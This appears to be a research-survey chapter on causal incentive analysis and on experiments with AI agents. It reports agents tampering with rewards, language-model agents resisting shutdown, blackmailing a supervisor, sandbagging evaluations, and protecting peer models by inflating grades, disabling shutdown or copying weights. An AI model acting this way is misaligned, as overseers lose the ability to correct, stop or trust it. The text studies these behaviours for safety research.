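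A path in a diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, since an arrow permits an effect without guaranteeing one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses diagrams to show that an agent has no reason to influence something, but never to show that it has one.

An actual incentive need not lead to manipulation either. Suppose polemical posts converted one moderate in ten instead of half. They would get 3.5 clicks from moderates and balanced posts would get 4, so the best policy would show moderates balanced posts. There would still be an incentive under the formula, because balanced posts would get only 3.8 clicks if opinions developed as they do under polemical posts. But the recommender would benefit from leaving opinions alone. The graph is the same in both cases, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge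 that it cannot be used to compare the strengths of incentives.

The definition also concerns optimal policies, which training may not find. A recommender might never show one user enough polemical posts to discover that they increase its reward, or it might learn a substitute for its objective, as the CoinRun agents did. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the 2021 analysis descriptive for a related reason. It proposes installing an incentive in a running system and measuring whether behaviour changes, because an incentive, however it is described, has no effect unless it enters the agent's decision problem.

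### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. A separately trained model predicts how often the user would click on the chosen posts, given the user's original opinions. The posts still affect the user's later opinions, but the change removes the arrow from those opinions to the utility, and so removes the path posts → influenced opinions → clicks. The recommender still gains by choosing posts that suit the user, through the path posts → predicted clicks.

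In the invented example, the prediction for a moderate is 4 clicks on balanced posts and 3 on polemical ones, as if the user's opinions stayed the same. The best policies under the two objectives are:

| | Reward for actual clicks | Reward for predicted clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Posts for moderates | polemical | balanced |
| Posts for partisans | polemical | polemical |
| Moderates who become partisans | 50% | 0% |
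| Actual clicks per user | 6.0 | 4.8 |

The redesign reduces clicks by a fifth. It also makes the recommender's model of the user useful, whereas the model made no difference when everyone received the same posts. Without the model, the best the recommender could do is show everyone polemical posts, for a predicted 4.0 clicks instead of 4.8. The model now has value of information, and the user's original opinions have a response incentive.

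The redesign can fail if engineers train the click model on past user data, which *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes as the usual practice. In the invented town, those data would show that people who started the month as moderates clicked on polemical posts 5.5 times, because half of them had become partisans by the time they clicked. The model would predict 5.5, and the recommender would go back to showing everyone polemical posts, with no change to its diagram.

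*Agent Incentives* states that the prediction must be about the original user, unaffected by earlier posts. It suggests training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the user saw it on its own. That would remove the influence of a long series of posts, but the designer would need records or experiments in which users saw single posts.

### Ignoring one route from action to reward

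Holding a user's opinions fixed in the objective is one case of a more general method, which removes any incentive for the agent to influence "delicate" parts of the environment. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses this term for parts that are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Political beliefs are an example, because few people would trust a company to decide which beliefs its recommender should encourage.

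Let Z be the delicate variables, a the agent's action and ā a default action. Instead of the ordinary expected utility, the agent maximises

E[U(a, Z_ā)]

This is the utility if the agent does a but Z develops as it would have under ā. It includes every effect of the action except the part that passes through Z. The designer must estimate Z_ā in a way that does not depend on the agent's action. Otherwise, the incentive returns. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest simulating a trusted default policy, assuming a rule for how Z normally changes, or keeping Z at its present value. The frozen model of the user's opinions is an example of the last option.

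One example of the method involves an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. If the person's position is delicate and the objective treats it as fixed, pushing gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path.

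The agent still reacts to changes it did not plan. When Farquhar, Carey and Everitt gave it a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path. They consider this responsiveness desirable in many cases. But the objective gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the river, so a designer who wants it to help must add that incentive separately.

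The researchers also tested the method on a simulated recommender. Neural networks chose articles for ten types of user, users became more interested in whatever topics they saw, and satisfied users returned more often. Periodically, copies of the most successful networks replaced the least successful. The researchers treated preferences as delicate but loyalty as fair to compete for. When they scored the networks with path-specific objectives, preferences drifted more slowly, accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and loyalty changed as before. Training time increased by less than 15 per cent.

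However, preferences kept drifting, and some drift occurred even when recommendations were completely random. The path-specific objective removes the recommender's incentive to change preferences, but any recommender that predicts well will keep showing people the same topics, which changes their preferences in this simulation. The method is safe only if Z is what the paper calls stable, meaning that actions taken for other reasons are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt think political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face many influences, but they add that stability is hard to prove.

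The objective is also difficult to estimate. Over more than one step, no experiment can measure it without further assumptions, because the experimenter would have to show a user polemical posts and observe their other consequences while the same user's opinions developed as if the posts had been balanced. A simulator can combine the two histories, but its estimate is only as accurate as its model of people. The designer must also find a way to observe beliefs and decide which parts of a person's life count as delicate.

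### When an agent can alter its own reward

A recommender that makes users emotional in order to collect more "likes" interferes with the process that produces its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this reward tampering. They distinguish changes to the reward function from changes to its input. An agent tampers with the function if it edits the program that calculates its reward or distorts the feedback that trains that program. A self-driving car tampers with the input if it exploits a fault in its GPS receiver so that it appears to have arrived.

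Their example of the first kind is a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two squares that change how much it earns for rocks and for diamonds. An ordinary agent uses these squares to make both valuable and collects both. On the diagram, the path runs from the agent's action through the next step's reward function to its reward.

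One redesign scores every imagined future with the reward function the agent has now. The agent's next action cannot change that function, so tampering no longer raises the score directly. Another path remains if the agent foresees that a new function would change its own later actions:

action → later reward function → later action → later state → score under the present function

An agent that takes this path into account gains by preserving its present function. In the grid, it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. If it instead plans as if it would follow the present function throughout, the path disappears and the user can correct it. The paper compares these designs with two others in which the agent learns what the user intends:

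| What the agent maximises | Best policy in the grid | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reward as it arrives | Changes both values and collects rocks and diamonds | Tampering pays |
| Score under the present function, foreseeing later changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks | Resists correction |
| Score under the present function, ignoring later changes | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds | Does not protect the function from accidents |
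| The user's intended reward, inferred from feedback | Visits the user, then collects diamonds | The designer must specify how feedback reveals intentions |
| The function that would have resulted from a safe default policy | Collects diamonds | Expensive to compute, and may ignore a genuine correction |

The agent in the third row may reverse its own work, for example by removing rocks it placed in the goal area before the correction. The design also assumes that the reward function affects only the agent. If other agents could read the reward function, changing it might persuade them to cooperate, which would restore the incentive to tamper. An agent that infers the user's intentions has a reason to seek more information, which is usually helpful, but the paper warns that it might interrogate the user by force.

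None of these designs stops an agent from feeding false information to a correct reward function. To prevent this, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest calculating reward from the agent's own beliefs about the world. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond over its camera lens can still know that no diamond is there. The agent would need a model of the world that tracks diamonds instead of just pixels, and the reward function would have to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Designers would also still have to specify a reward that reflects what they want.

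### Where the diagram comes from

All these conclusions depend on drawing the right diagram. Designers know some of the arrows because they choose the agent's inputs and objective. But they need measurements of the kind used on deployed systems to find out whether posts change people's opinions. It can also be unclear which parts of a system should count as decisions.

Kenton and colleagues define an agent causally, as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. To make this testable, they pair each variable in the graph with a mechanism variable, which represents the rule or probabilities that determine the original variable. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy.

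In their example, a mouse steps left or right on ice. It goes where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Stepping right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and stepping left with probability 0.30. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, and gives the mouse a chance to learn about each change:

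1. Move the cheese so that it is usually on the left. The mouse starts stepping left, so its rule depends on where the cheese is.
2. Put the cheese back and alter the ice so that the mouse usually slips. It again steps left, so its rule also depends on the ice.
3. Make the mouse's chance of cheese independent of its position. It stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese.
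4. Make the mouse's step irrelevant to where it ends up. It stops adapting to the cheese as well, so it had been adapting for the sake of what its steps achieved.

The step is the decision and the cheese is the utility. The full procedure holds the other mechanisms fixed during each comparison. Kenton and colleagues prove that it recovers the correct diagram under several assumptions, including that the agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can set every mechanism.

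A thermostat on its own fails this test. Suppose it switches a heater on whenever the room is below 18 degrees, and someone rewires the heater to cool the room. The thermostat will keep switching it on as the room gets colder, because its rule does not depend on what the heater does. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent.

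The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning. A policy that no longer learns will generally not adapt to a change in what its actions do, but retraining it in the changed environment would produce a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy. This suits an analysis done before training, which is about the behaviour the objective would reward.

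The mechanisms also reveal the fault in the click model trained on past data. If polemical posts stopped changing people's opinions, new records would show moderates clicking on those posts 3 times instead of 5.5. The retrained click model would then predict fewer clicks on them, and the retrained recommender would switch to balanced posts. The recommender's policy therefore depends on how posts change opinions, but the ordinary diagram has no path showing this dependence. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical tests are reliable only when no mechanism other than an agent's policy responds to another mechanism.

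Leaving decisions out of a diagram can cause a similar mistake. In an actor-critic system, one component chooses actions and another, the critic, predicts their reward. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent can make the system appear to have no incentive to influence its surroundings, because the critic is trained only to predict accurately. Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies two agents, so the 2021 test for a single decision does not apply. When the whole system is treated as one agent, the analysis shows the expected incentive to influence the reward.

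The procedure cannot tell that a person and a robot are separate agents if they share the same utility, and its result depends on which variables the modeller includes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that two versions of essentially the same model, one with mechanism variables and one without, can lead to different conclusions about whether an agent is present. It proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness instead of a yes-or-no definition. For a recommender, the experiment also has to take place in a simulator or on paper, because nobody can reset how a population reacts to polemical posts.

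### A training method based on the path test

Researchers have continued to build on these diagrams. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists honesty, deception and manipulation among the concepts that related models have helped define. The most direct application to trained systems is a Google DeepMind method designed for agents that carry out tasks over several steps, described in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025).

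Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. An agent can therefore learn to use an early step to make a later reward easier to get, even if the people supervising it would object to the plan. MONA trains each action only on

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful the action will be later. The paper uses the path test to prove that later states and rewards have no instrumental control incentive under this objective. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to help.

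In one experiment, language models based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older model, first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught them to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Their measured reward was high, but their code did badly on a separate set of good tests. Models trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote much better code. The researchers repeated both kinds of training ten times.

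They also tried a loan task in which a monitor checked for references to an applicant's nationality, and a grid world in which an agent could block the camera that counted its successes. Ordinary training led to the unwanted strategy in both tasks, but MONA did not. Because each comparison kept the environment the same and changed the objective, these results are evidence that removing the path can change what trained agents do. But the researchers built the environments to allow the unwanted strategies, so the results do not show how often such strategies arise elsewhere.

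MONA leaves the agent with an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a poor action look promising to a human rater. It also cannot prevent a single undesirable action that gets a high reward, such as a flattering answer. The agent also misses good strategies that the overseer does not understand. In early 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues judged this loss too great to recommend the method for the systems of the time, and proposed it for future systems with strongly superhuman abilities.

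The method can fail in the same way as the predicted clicks. If the overseer bases approval on how the agent's earlier actions turned out, the objective again depends on those outcomes. In the experiments, strategies that exploited the reward over several steps could then reappear, even though training still optimised only one step ahead.

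## Why language-model agents resist shutdown

An agent with a task to finish can gain by staying switched on. A causal influence diagram would include a path from the agent's decision, through whether it is still running, to the finished task. As with the recommender, such a path shows only that an incentive is possible. An agent that interferes with its own shutdown may be acting on that incentive, but it may also have misunderstood its instructions, or it may value survival for its own sake.

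In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, reported resistance to shutdown in language-model agents, which are language models that can run commands on a computer. Other researchers soon disputed the cause. Outsiders cannot inspect the networks of most of these models, so they have mainly changed the prompt and recorded how the behaviour changed. The prompt is part of the agent's input, so each change to it is an intervention.

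### Maths problems and an announced shutdown

Palisade gave each model some simple maths problems, which it had to request one at a time. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request would shut down the computer. It could make the request and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on. In the first tests, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons in writing before it acts, interfered in 79 of 100 runs. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never did.

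Palisade then ran a much larger study. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, describe more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. They varied what the prompt said about shutdown, from nothing at all to an order that it should take priority over every other instruction. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives these rates for the three most capable models:

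| Instruction about shutdown | How often models resisted |
|---|---|
| None | 88 to 95% (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) |
| Allow it | GPT-5 0%, o3 2%, Grok 4 72% |
| Allow it even if this interferes with the task | Grok 4 67% |
| Allowing it takes priority over literally any other instruction | Grok 4 2% |

A plain instruction was enough for GPT-5 and almost enough for o3, while Grok 4 mostly ignored everything short of the strongest wording.

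Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user prompt, which holds the user's request. This happened even though companies generally train models to put the developer first. Some models interfered with shutdown up to 97 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 96 to 98) despite an explicit instruction not to. That figure probably comes from tests with the instruction in the system prompt, because the highest rate in the table for the user prompt is 72 per cent.

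### Settling which instruction comes first

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes how the company's interpretability team built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. The model had to submit all its answers at the end, so a shutdown halfway through would lose them. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem immediately after the announcement. It counted looking at a file first or trying to submit the answers early as non-compliance, whereas Palisade had counted only successful sabotage.

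| Condition | Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| A warning that shutdown may come, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| An instruction that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three conditions. Results this uniform don't rule out rare failures. A model that resisted in 0.3 per cent of runs would have a 5 per cent chance of showing no resistance in 1,000 runs, and a model that resisted in 0.6 per cent would have the same chance in 500.

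Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to find a way to finish the task, or at least to avoid losing its answers. Google DeepMind concludes that the model did not know which of two instructions took priority. On this view, the behaviour is a warning about accidents, where neither the user nor the model intends harm, and is poor evidence that models pursue their own agenda. The team does not rule out a mild preference for survival, but argues that the environment contains too many confounders to measure one.

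Most of the resistance that persisted in Palisade's larger study came from Grok 4, which DeepMind did not test, so the two studies' results conflict less than they seem to.

### Ambiguity or a motive that lost

If an instruction stops a model from resisting shutdown, the instruction may have clarified what the user wanted, or it may have outweighed a motive to resist that the model already had.

A hypothetical example shows how far DeepMind's conditions can separate the possible motives. An agent resists if it gives more total weight to finishing its task and surviving than to the instruction to allow shutdown. The instruction has a weight of 2 if it is ordinary and 10 if it gives shutdown priority.

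| | Task-driven agent | Mixed agent | Survival-driven agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull of the unfinished task | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Pull of survival | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Ordinary instruction, task unfinished | resists | resists | resists |
| Shutdown has priority, task unfinished | complies | complies | complies |
| Ordinary instruction, task finished | complies | complies | resists |

The priority instruction produced the most striking result, but that result does not distinguish between these agents. Letting the agent finish its task first is more informative because it rules out a survival motive strong enough to override an ordinary instruction. It does not rule out the mixed agent, which would have complied in every condition if it had not had a small interest in survival.

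The threat of replacement could have revealed the mixed agent, but the team tested it only with an instruction that gave shutdown priority. If that instruction has a pull of 10, for example, doubling the pull of survival from 1 to 2 makes no difference. Testing the threat with the weaker warning, which Gemini obeyed 84 per cent of the time, could have shown an effect. In a similar early test, Palisade told models that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again, and all the models it tested resisted more often. But Palisade considered this prompt particularly unrealistic and thought the models had probably recognised it as fiction.

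The calculation also treats every instruction as a weight, so it cannot represent an instruction that only gives the agent information about what the user wants. An experimenter could separate the effect of information from that of obedience by telling the model that nobody needs the remaining answers, without mentioning shutdown. If uncertainty about priorities causes the resistance, this should remove most of it.

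In the comments under Google DeepMind's post, a critic defended the view that the models had a motive to avoid shutdown, because staying on would help them finish their tasks, but that explicit instructions outweighed it. The critic's argument relies on instrumental convergence, the theory that agents with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Developers can forbid one such behaviour at a time, but an instruction about shutdown will not prevent other such behaviours that nobody thought to mention. The critic also expects instrumental reasoning to influence models more as companies train them on longer tasks.

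One of the investigators replied by distinguishing between a model that protects the task it has just received and one that tries to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The investigator accepted that the experiments fit the first tendency but said they no longer provide evidence for the second. The difference matters because a developer who can set a model's goal in each session can also set limits that override that goal. The critic answered that the danger is much the same if a model works out afresh in each session that staying on would be useful.

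The two largely agree about what happened in the maths environment but disagree about whether written limits will continue to work. The experiments give some support to each side. Grok 4's fall from 67 to 2 per cent suggests that a firm enough limit can restrain even a model that often resisted shutdown. But all the successful prompts mentioned shutdown, and the investigator doubted that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would have been enough, since that intent was unclear in so strange a situation. This supports the critic's point about behaviour nobody thought to forbid.

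Thorstad gives several reasons to doubt that the results support fears that future systems would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe. The models were tested on only one task, the task was harmless, and most of the resistance that remained after they were told to allow shutdown came from one of the thirteen models. The harmlessness of the task is the strongest reason, because a model that cares about people would have grounds to accept a shutdown that prevents a disaster but not one that interrupts some arithmetic. The concentration of resistance in one model is less reassuring, because without the instruction to allow shutdown, o3 and GPT-5 resisted at least 88 per cent of the time, and developers may not always think to include it.

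### What a new prompt changes

Rewriting a prompt may change more than the suspected cause. DeepMind's priority instruction also told the model to keep requesting problems after the shutdown announcement. The team had added this because Gemini sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown, which the strict measure counted as a failure. The rise in compliance from 84 to 100 per cent therefore combines the effect of telling the model what took priority with the effect of telling it how to comply. The added instruction may also partly explain why Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than DeepMind's, even in DeepMind's own environment.

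In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya (2026) varied prompts to study sandbagging, deliberately doing badly on a test. They told DeepSeek R1 that they were evaluating it for deployment. According to a file in its environment, a model scoring above 50 per cent in arithmetic would not be deployed and would have to unlearn some of what it knew. R1 could score nearly 100 per cent, but it scored 50 per cent or less in about 60 per cent of runs.

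R1's reasoning suggests a motive for this other than self-protection. The prompt said that the testers wanted to determine whether the model could be deployed, and R1 often quoted this sentence and concluded that they wanted a low score. When Gerson and Aditya removed the sentence, made the file longer, and labelled the passage about consequences as one for developers that models should ignore, low scores fell to 6.5 per cent of runs. In another version, which moved the passage to a list of past changes at the end of the file, the rate was 4.2 per cent. For o3, the rate fell from 31.6 per cent to zero.

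They conclude that ambiguity fully explains the sandbagging, but the experiment doesn't support so strong a claim. Both new versions also made the threat easier to overlook, and one told the model to disregard it. A model that wanted to be deployed might have scored well simply because it ignored the consequences. Removing only the misleading sentence would have been a cleaner test. The case is even weaker for o3, because OpenAI does not release the model's full reasoning. *Why did my model do that?*, which applies several methods to such questions, rates changing the prompt as by far the most effective way to test a hypothesis, but warns that it can be hard to determine what a prompt change has altered.

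### Resistance without a task to protect

If models resist only to finish their work, the resistance should disappear when no work is at stake. Anthropic tested this in 2025 with a scenario in which a model reads a fictional company's emails and learns that a supervisor who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair. Most models still resorted to blackmail in a condition where they had no explicit goal and the replacement was described as having exactly the same priorities, so that only the model's own place was at stake.

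This behaviour therefore does not require a conflict with an assigned goal, but the condition leaves other explanations open. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others doubted that the replacement shared their priorities, distrusted the supervisor because of the affair, or reasoned that the company would suffer without them. Anthropic thought that a desire to survive, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up probably all contributed. The emails also supply a threat and an obvious way to stop it. Gerson and Aditya advise against such nudges, because a model may infer from them what it is supposed to do.

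Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Google DeepMind researchers traced earlier findings of blackmail and similar behaviour largely to prompt language stressing how important it was to achieve the goal. Without that language, the risk dropped to almost nothing. They also found that businesses almost never use such language in real prompts, so the earlier rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's results in the condition without a goal, though a prompt can stress the importance of the work in other ways.

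In another experiment, the model's own survival is not at stake either. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) tested whether models would protect another AI system, the peer. In a typical scenario, a model has to grade the peer's answers, and company policy is to shut down any system that scores below a threshold. An accurate grade would put the peer below that threshold. Nobody asks the model to protect the peer, and its only information about their relationship is a record of past interactions.

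All eight models tested acted in some way to protect a peer model, such as by inflating its grades, disabling the shutdown setting or copying its weights (the numbers that make up its network) to another server. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a friendly peer in 99.7 per cent of trials. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts had not stressed the importance of completing the task, so goal-emphasising language does not easily explain the behaviour.

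For inflated grades, the researchers subtract the rate in a baseline condition:

effect = P(inflated grade | shutdown policy) − P(inflated grade | no shutdown policy)

A model that is merely generous or bad at marking inflates grades in both conditions, so its measured effect is about zero. The rates for disabling shutdown and copying weights have no such baseline. A model might copy a large, valuable-looking file because deleting it seems wasteful. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up that reports resistance despite user instructions, controls for this possibility by replacing the peer's weights with a database of customer transactions. If a model rescued the database just as often, it would be protecting valuable files rather than the peer.

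The record of past interactions may also be a nudge. In the friendly condition, it describes 47 rounds of games that earned the peer a trust score of 9.5 out of 10. This is irrelevant to marking arithmetic, so a model could reasonably infer that it was included for a reason. The researchers varied the record to test its influence. All seven models in the version that Kahn describes still protected a hostile peer with a score of 2.1 to some degree, though less than a friendly one. A good relationship increases the behaviour but isn't necessary for it.

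The record also affected how models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its shutdown in 31 per cent of trials on average when it had a peer and in 1 per cent when it had none. A strong general drive to survive should have appeared in both cases. Song's team lists four possible causes: role-playing, imitation of patterns in the training data, an overgeneralised idea of harm and a real motive to preserve. Song says the team does not know which is right.

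### Does the written reason make a difference?

The models in Anthropic's scenario sometimes wrote that their survival came first, then blackmailed the supervisor. Writing this may have led to the blackmail, or the model may have reached the same decision without it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches* by resampling. Because a model's reasoning involves randomness, the same prompt can produce many different chains of thought (the written reasoning before an answer), so researchers can return to any sentence and let the model continue differently.

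They used four models with openly available weights, including DeepSeek R1, and collected 20 chains of thought from each that ended in blackmail. The basic procedure for a sentence Sᵢ is:

1. Keep everything the model wrote before Sᵢ.
2. Have it write the rest again 100 times, starting with a new sentence in place of Sᵢ.
3. Keep the continuations whose new sentence differs in meaning from Sᵢ.
4. Compare how these end with how continuations that contain Sᵢ end.

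This can miss an important idea, because a model that doesn't write it now may write it three sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore also replace later sentences that repeat the idea, and count how many replacements it takes before the idea stays away. They call this number resilience. The sentence's importance is then

D_KL[p(A′ | the idea never reappears) ‖ p(A)]

where A is the outcome with the sentence present and A′ the outcome after resampling. The outcomes fall into six kinds, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. D_KL is the same measure of divergence as the KL term in chatbot training.

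Sentences about self-preservation were the least resilient kind in all four models, disappearing after about one to four replacements. Their importance, measured as a divergence, was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, a divergence of 0.003 corresponds to a shift from 50 to about 54 per cent. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing an email to the supervisor about the affair, mattered more. Macar and colleagues suggest that statements about survival are mostly after-the-fact rationalisations.

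That is good evidence against the sentences as causes, but weaker evidence against the motive. The threat of shutdown might create a tendency inside the network that produces both the sentence and the blackmail:

threat → tendency → sentence

threat → tendency → blackmail

Here the tendency to resist shutdown is a confounder. Deleting the sentence would not remove that tendency, so the model would blackmail the supervisor just as often. To test the tendency itself, researchers would need to intervene inside the network, for example with activation patching, or change the threat.

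A further experiment by Macar and colleagues shows that a cause can influence a model's answer without appearing in the text. They gave a smaller reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B, and chose 40 questions where a wrong hint made the model noticeably more likely to give the hinted answer. For each question, they found a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening sentences of that chain of thought into a prompt with no hint and let the model finish.

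As the researchers copied more sentences, the model gave the hinted answer more often, and the rate usually rose gradually. The hint had influenced many small choices in the reasoning. For example, the word "Wait", which these models often use when they start to reconsider, appeared 30 per cent less often when there was a hint. A desire to survive could shape a chain of thought in the same way. If so, removing the few sentences that mention survival would have little effect.

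Resampling a model's reasoning can reveal effects that handwritten edits miss. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to stop. Sentences written by hand, or taken from other models or other runs, changed the rate of blackmail very little on average. They often did not fit the preceding text, and the model ignored them or soon overrode them. Sentences that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. An experimenter who used only handwritten edits could wrongly conclude that the reasoning had no influence on the action.

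The importance measure keeps only continuations in which the idea never returns. These may differ from the others in other ways too, so the measure is not a pure intervention. This selection should have little effect on the results for self-preservation, which disappeared easily, but it could distort the results for plans, which the models kept writing again.

### When the model suspects a test

A model that believes it is in a test may behave differently from one that believes the shutdown is real. Gemini often wrote that the shutdown announcement might be a trick, or that the real puzzle was to finish the maths despite it. An AI judge found such thoughts in 33 per cent of the non-compliant runs without a warning and 89 per cent of those with one. Google DeepMind partly checked the judge's results by hand.

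These shares can be combined with the compliance rates, in a calculation that is not in the post:

| Share of all runs | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Complied | 7% | 84% |
| Did not comply, suspected a puzzle | 31% | 14% |
| Did not comply, expressed no such suspicion | 62% | 2% |

In nearly all the cases where Gemini still resisted shutdown after receiving the warning, it suspected that the shutdown was part of the challenge. This is consistent with the suspicion causing the resistance, but does not establish it. The post gives no figure for how often Gemini had the same suspicion and complied, and the warning may have made the situation look more like a puzzle.

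Anthropic's scenario showed the opposite association, with models blackmailing more often when they wrote that the situation was real than when they wrote that it was a test. A model that suspects it is being tested may try to solve the puzzle in one environment and to impress its examiners in another, so researchers cannot apply a single correction to all such experiments.

The suspicion can also confound the relationship between a model's stated reasons and its actions. If a model thinks the emails are fiction, that belief may lead it both to write dramatic lines about survival and to play the blackmailer, although neither causes the other. The suspicion can distort experiments that raise the stakes, too. If researchers add to the prompt that the model will never run again, resistance may increase because the model values survival or because the prompt now reads like a story about a rebellious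 machine.

One possible intervention is to tell a model that it is in a test. When researchers did this with newer models in Anthropic's scenarios, behaviour improved only slightly. This does not show that believing it is in a test has little influence on a model's behaviour, because a model that is told may not believe it, and a model that isn't told may suspect a test anyway.

The other approach is to make the environment more convincing, which Gerson and Aditya treat as a requirement of good design. This is difficult even with care. The peer experiments in *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* ran agents on ordinary commercial software, with working servers and a dummy file in place of the peer's weights. In 16 runs the agents inspected the file and found that it was almost entirely zeros, and in two of those they also found the program that faked its size. The researchers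 saw no major change in behaviour as a result, but they expect more capable agents to detect simulations more often.

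## Finding the step that made a team of agents fail

The shutdown experiments compared how often models resisted under different prompts, but after a single failure, an engineer wants to know what made that run go wrong.

Déletang and colleagues ask this kind of question about one agent. Two identical rooms each contain a red pill and a green pill, and one of the two gates to the rooms opens at random. An unknown agent goes through the right gate and takes the red pill. Would it have taken the red pill if the left gate had opened instead?

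In a simulator, the analyst could replay the episode with the other gate open, but Déletang and colleagues assume that she has only the recording. They trained one agent to collect red pills and another to collect green ones, and gave the unknown agent even odds of being either kind. Once it has taken a red pill, the probability that it seeks red is 0.996. The published figures imply that a red-seeker takes the red pill behind either gate with probability 0.996, and a green-seeker with probability 0.004. The answer is therefore

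0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.992

This number depends on the population of agents as well as on the recording. Suppose the population had also contained an equally common third kind that takes red behind the right gate and green behind the left. The recording would fit that kind as well as it fits a red-seeker, and the answer would drop to about one half. Déletang and colleagues accept that meaningful counterfactual claims about an agent require a suitable population to compare it with. The Gumbel-max replays of patients' histories also needed an assumption from outside the data.

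### When either of two errors is enough

An actual cause is an event that brought about a particular outcome. Under the simplest test, called the "but-for" test, event C caused outcome E if both happened and E would not have happened without C. The second condition is a counterfactual, so an analyst can check it by replaying the episode without C.

Suppose a customer asks a team of agents for a trip on 5/6, meaning 5 June, but the flight agent and the hotel agent both book for 6 May. The trip fails if either booking is wrong, so correcting only one of them would not save it. By the "but for" test, neither error caused the failure, even though nothing else went wrong.

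Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl fixed the test by letting the analyst change the circumstances first. If the hotel agent had read the date correctly, the trip would have failed with the flight error and succeeded without it, so the flight error is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the hotel error. Their definition restricts which changes are allowed. In particular, the failure must still happen in the changed circumstances when the suspected cause is present. A harmless event, such as the choice of a window seat, doesn't count as a cause because no allowed change makes the trip's success depend on it.

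In a later version, Halpern allowed the analyst to hold other events fixed only as they actually happened. Under that version, the two errors together are the cause, and each error is part of it.

### Reading the log

Companies increasingly build teams of language-model agents, in which an orchestrator typically plans the work and instructs specialists that, for example, browse the web or write code. When a run fails, its log may be a hundred steps long. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a language model could find the fault by reading the log. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed attempts by 127 systems to answer questions that require research. Most of the systems are teams generated by an algorithm, with logs of at most ten steps. The other logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and run from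 5 to 130 steps.

The dataset labels each failure with a decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. In symbols, Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and step t is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

The definition keeps everything before step t and adjusts the later actions "to ensure correctness". If the adjustment includes the trip's hotel booking, the flight agent's earlier mistake is decisive. If the hotel agent instead acts again and misreads the date again, the log has no decisive step.

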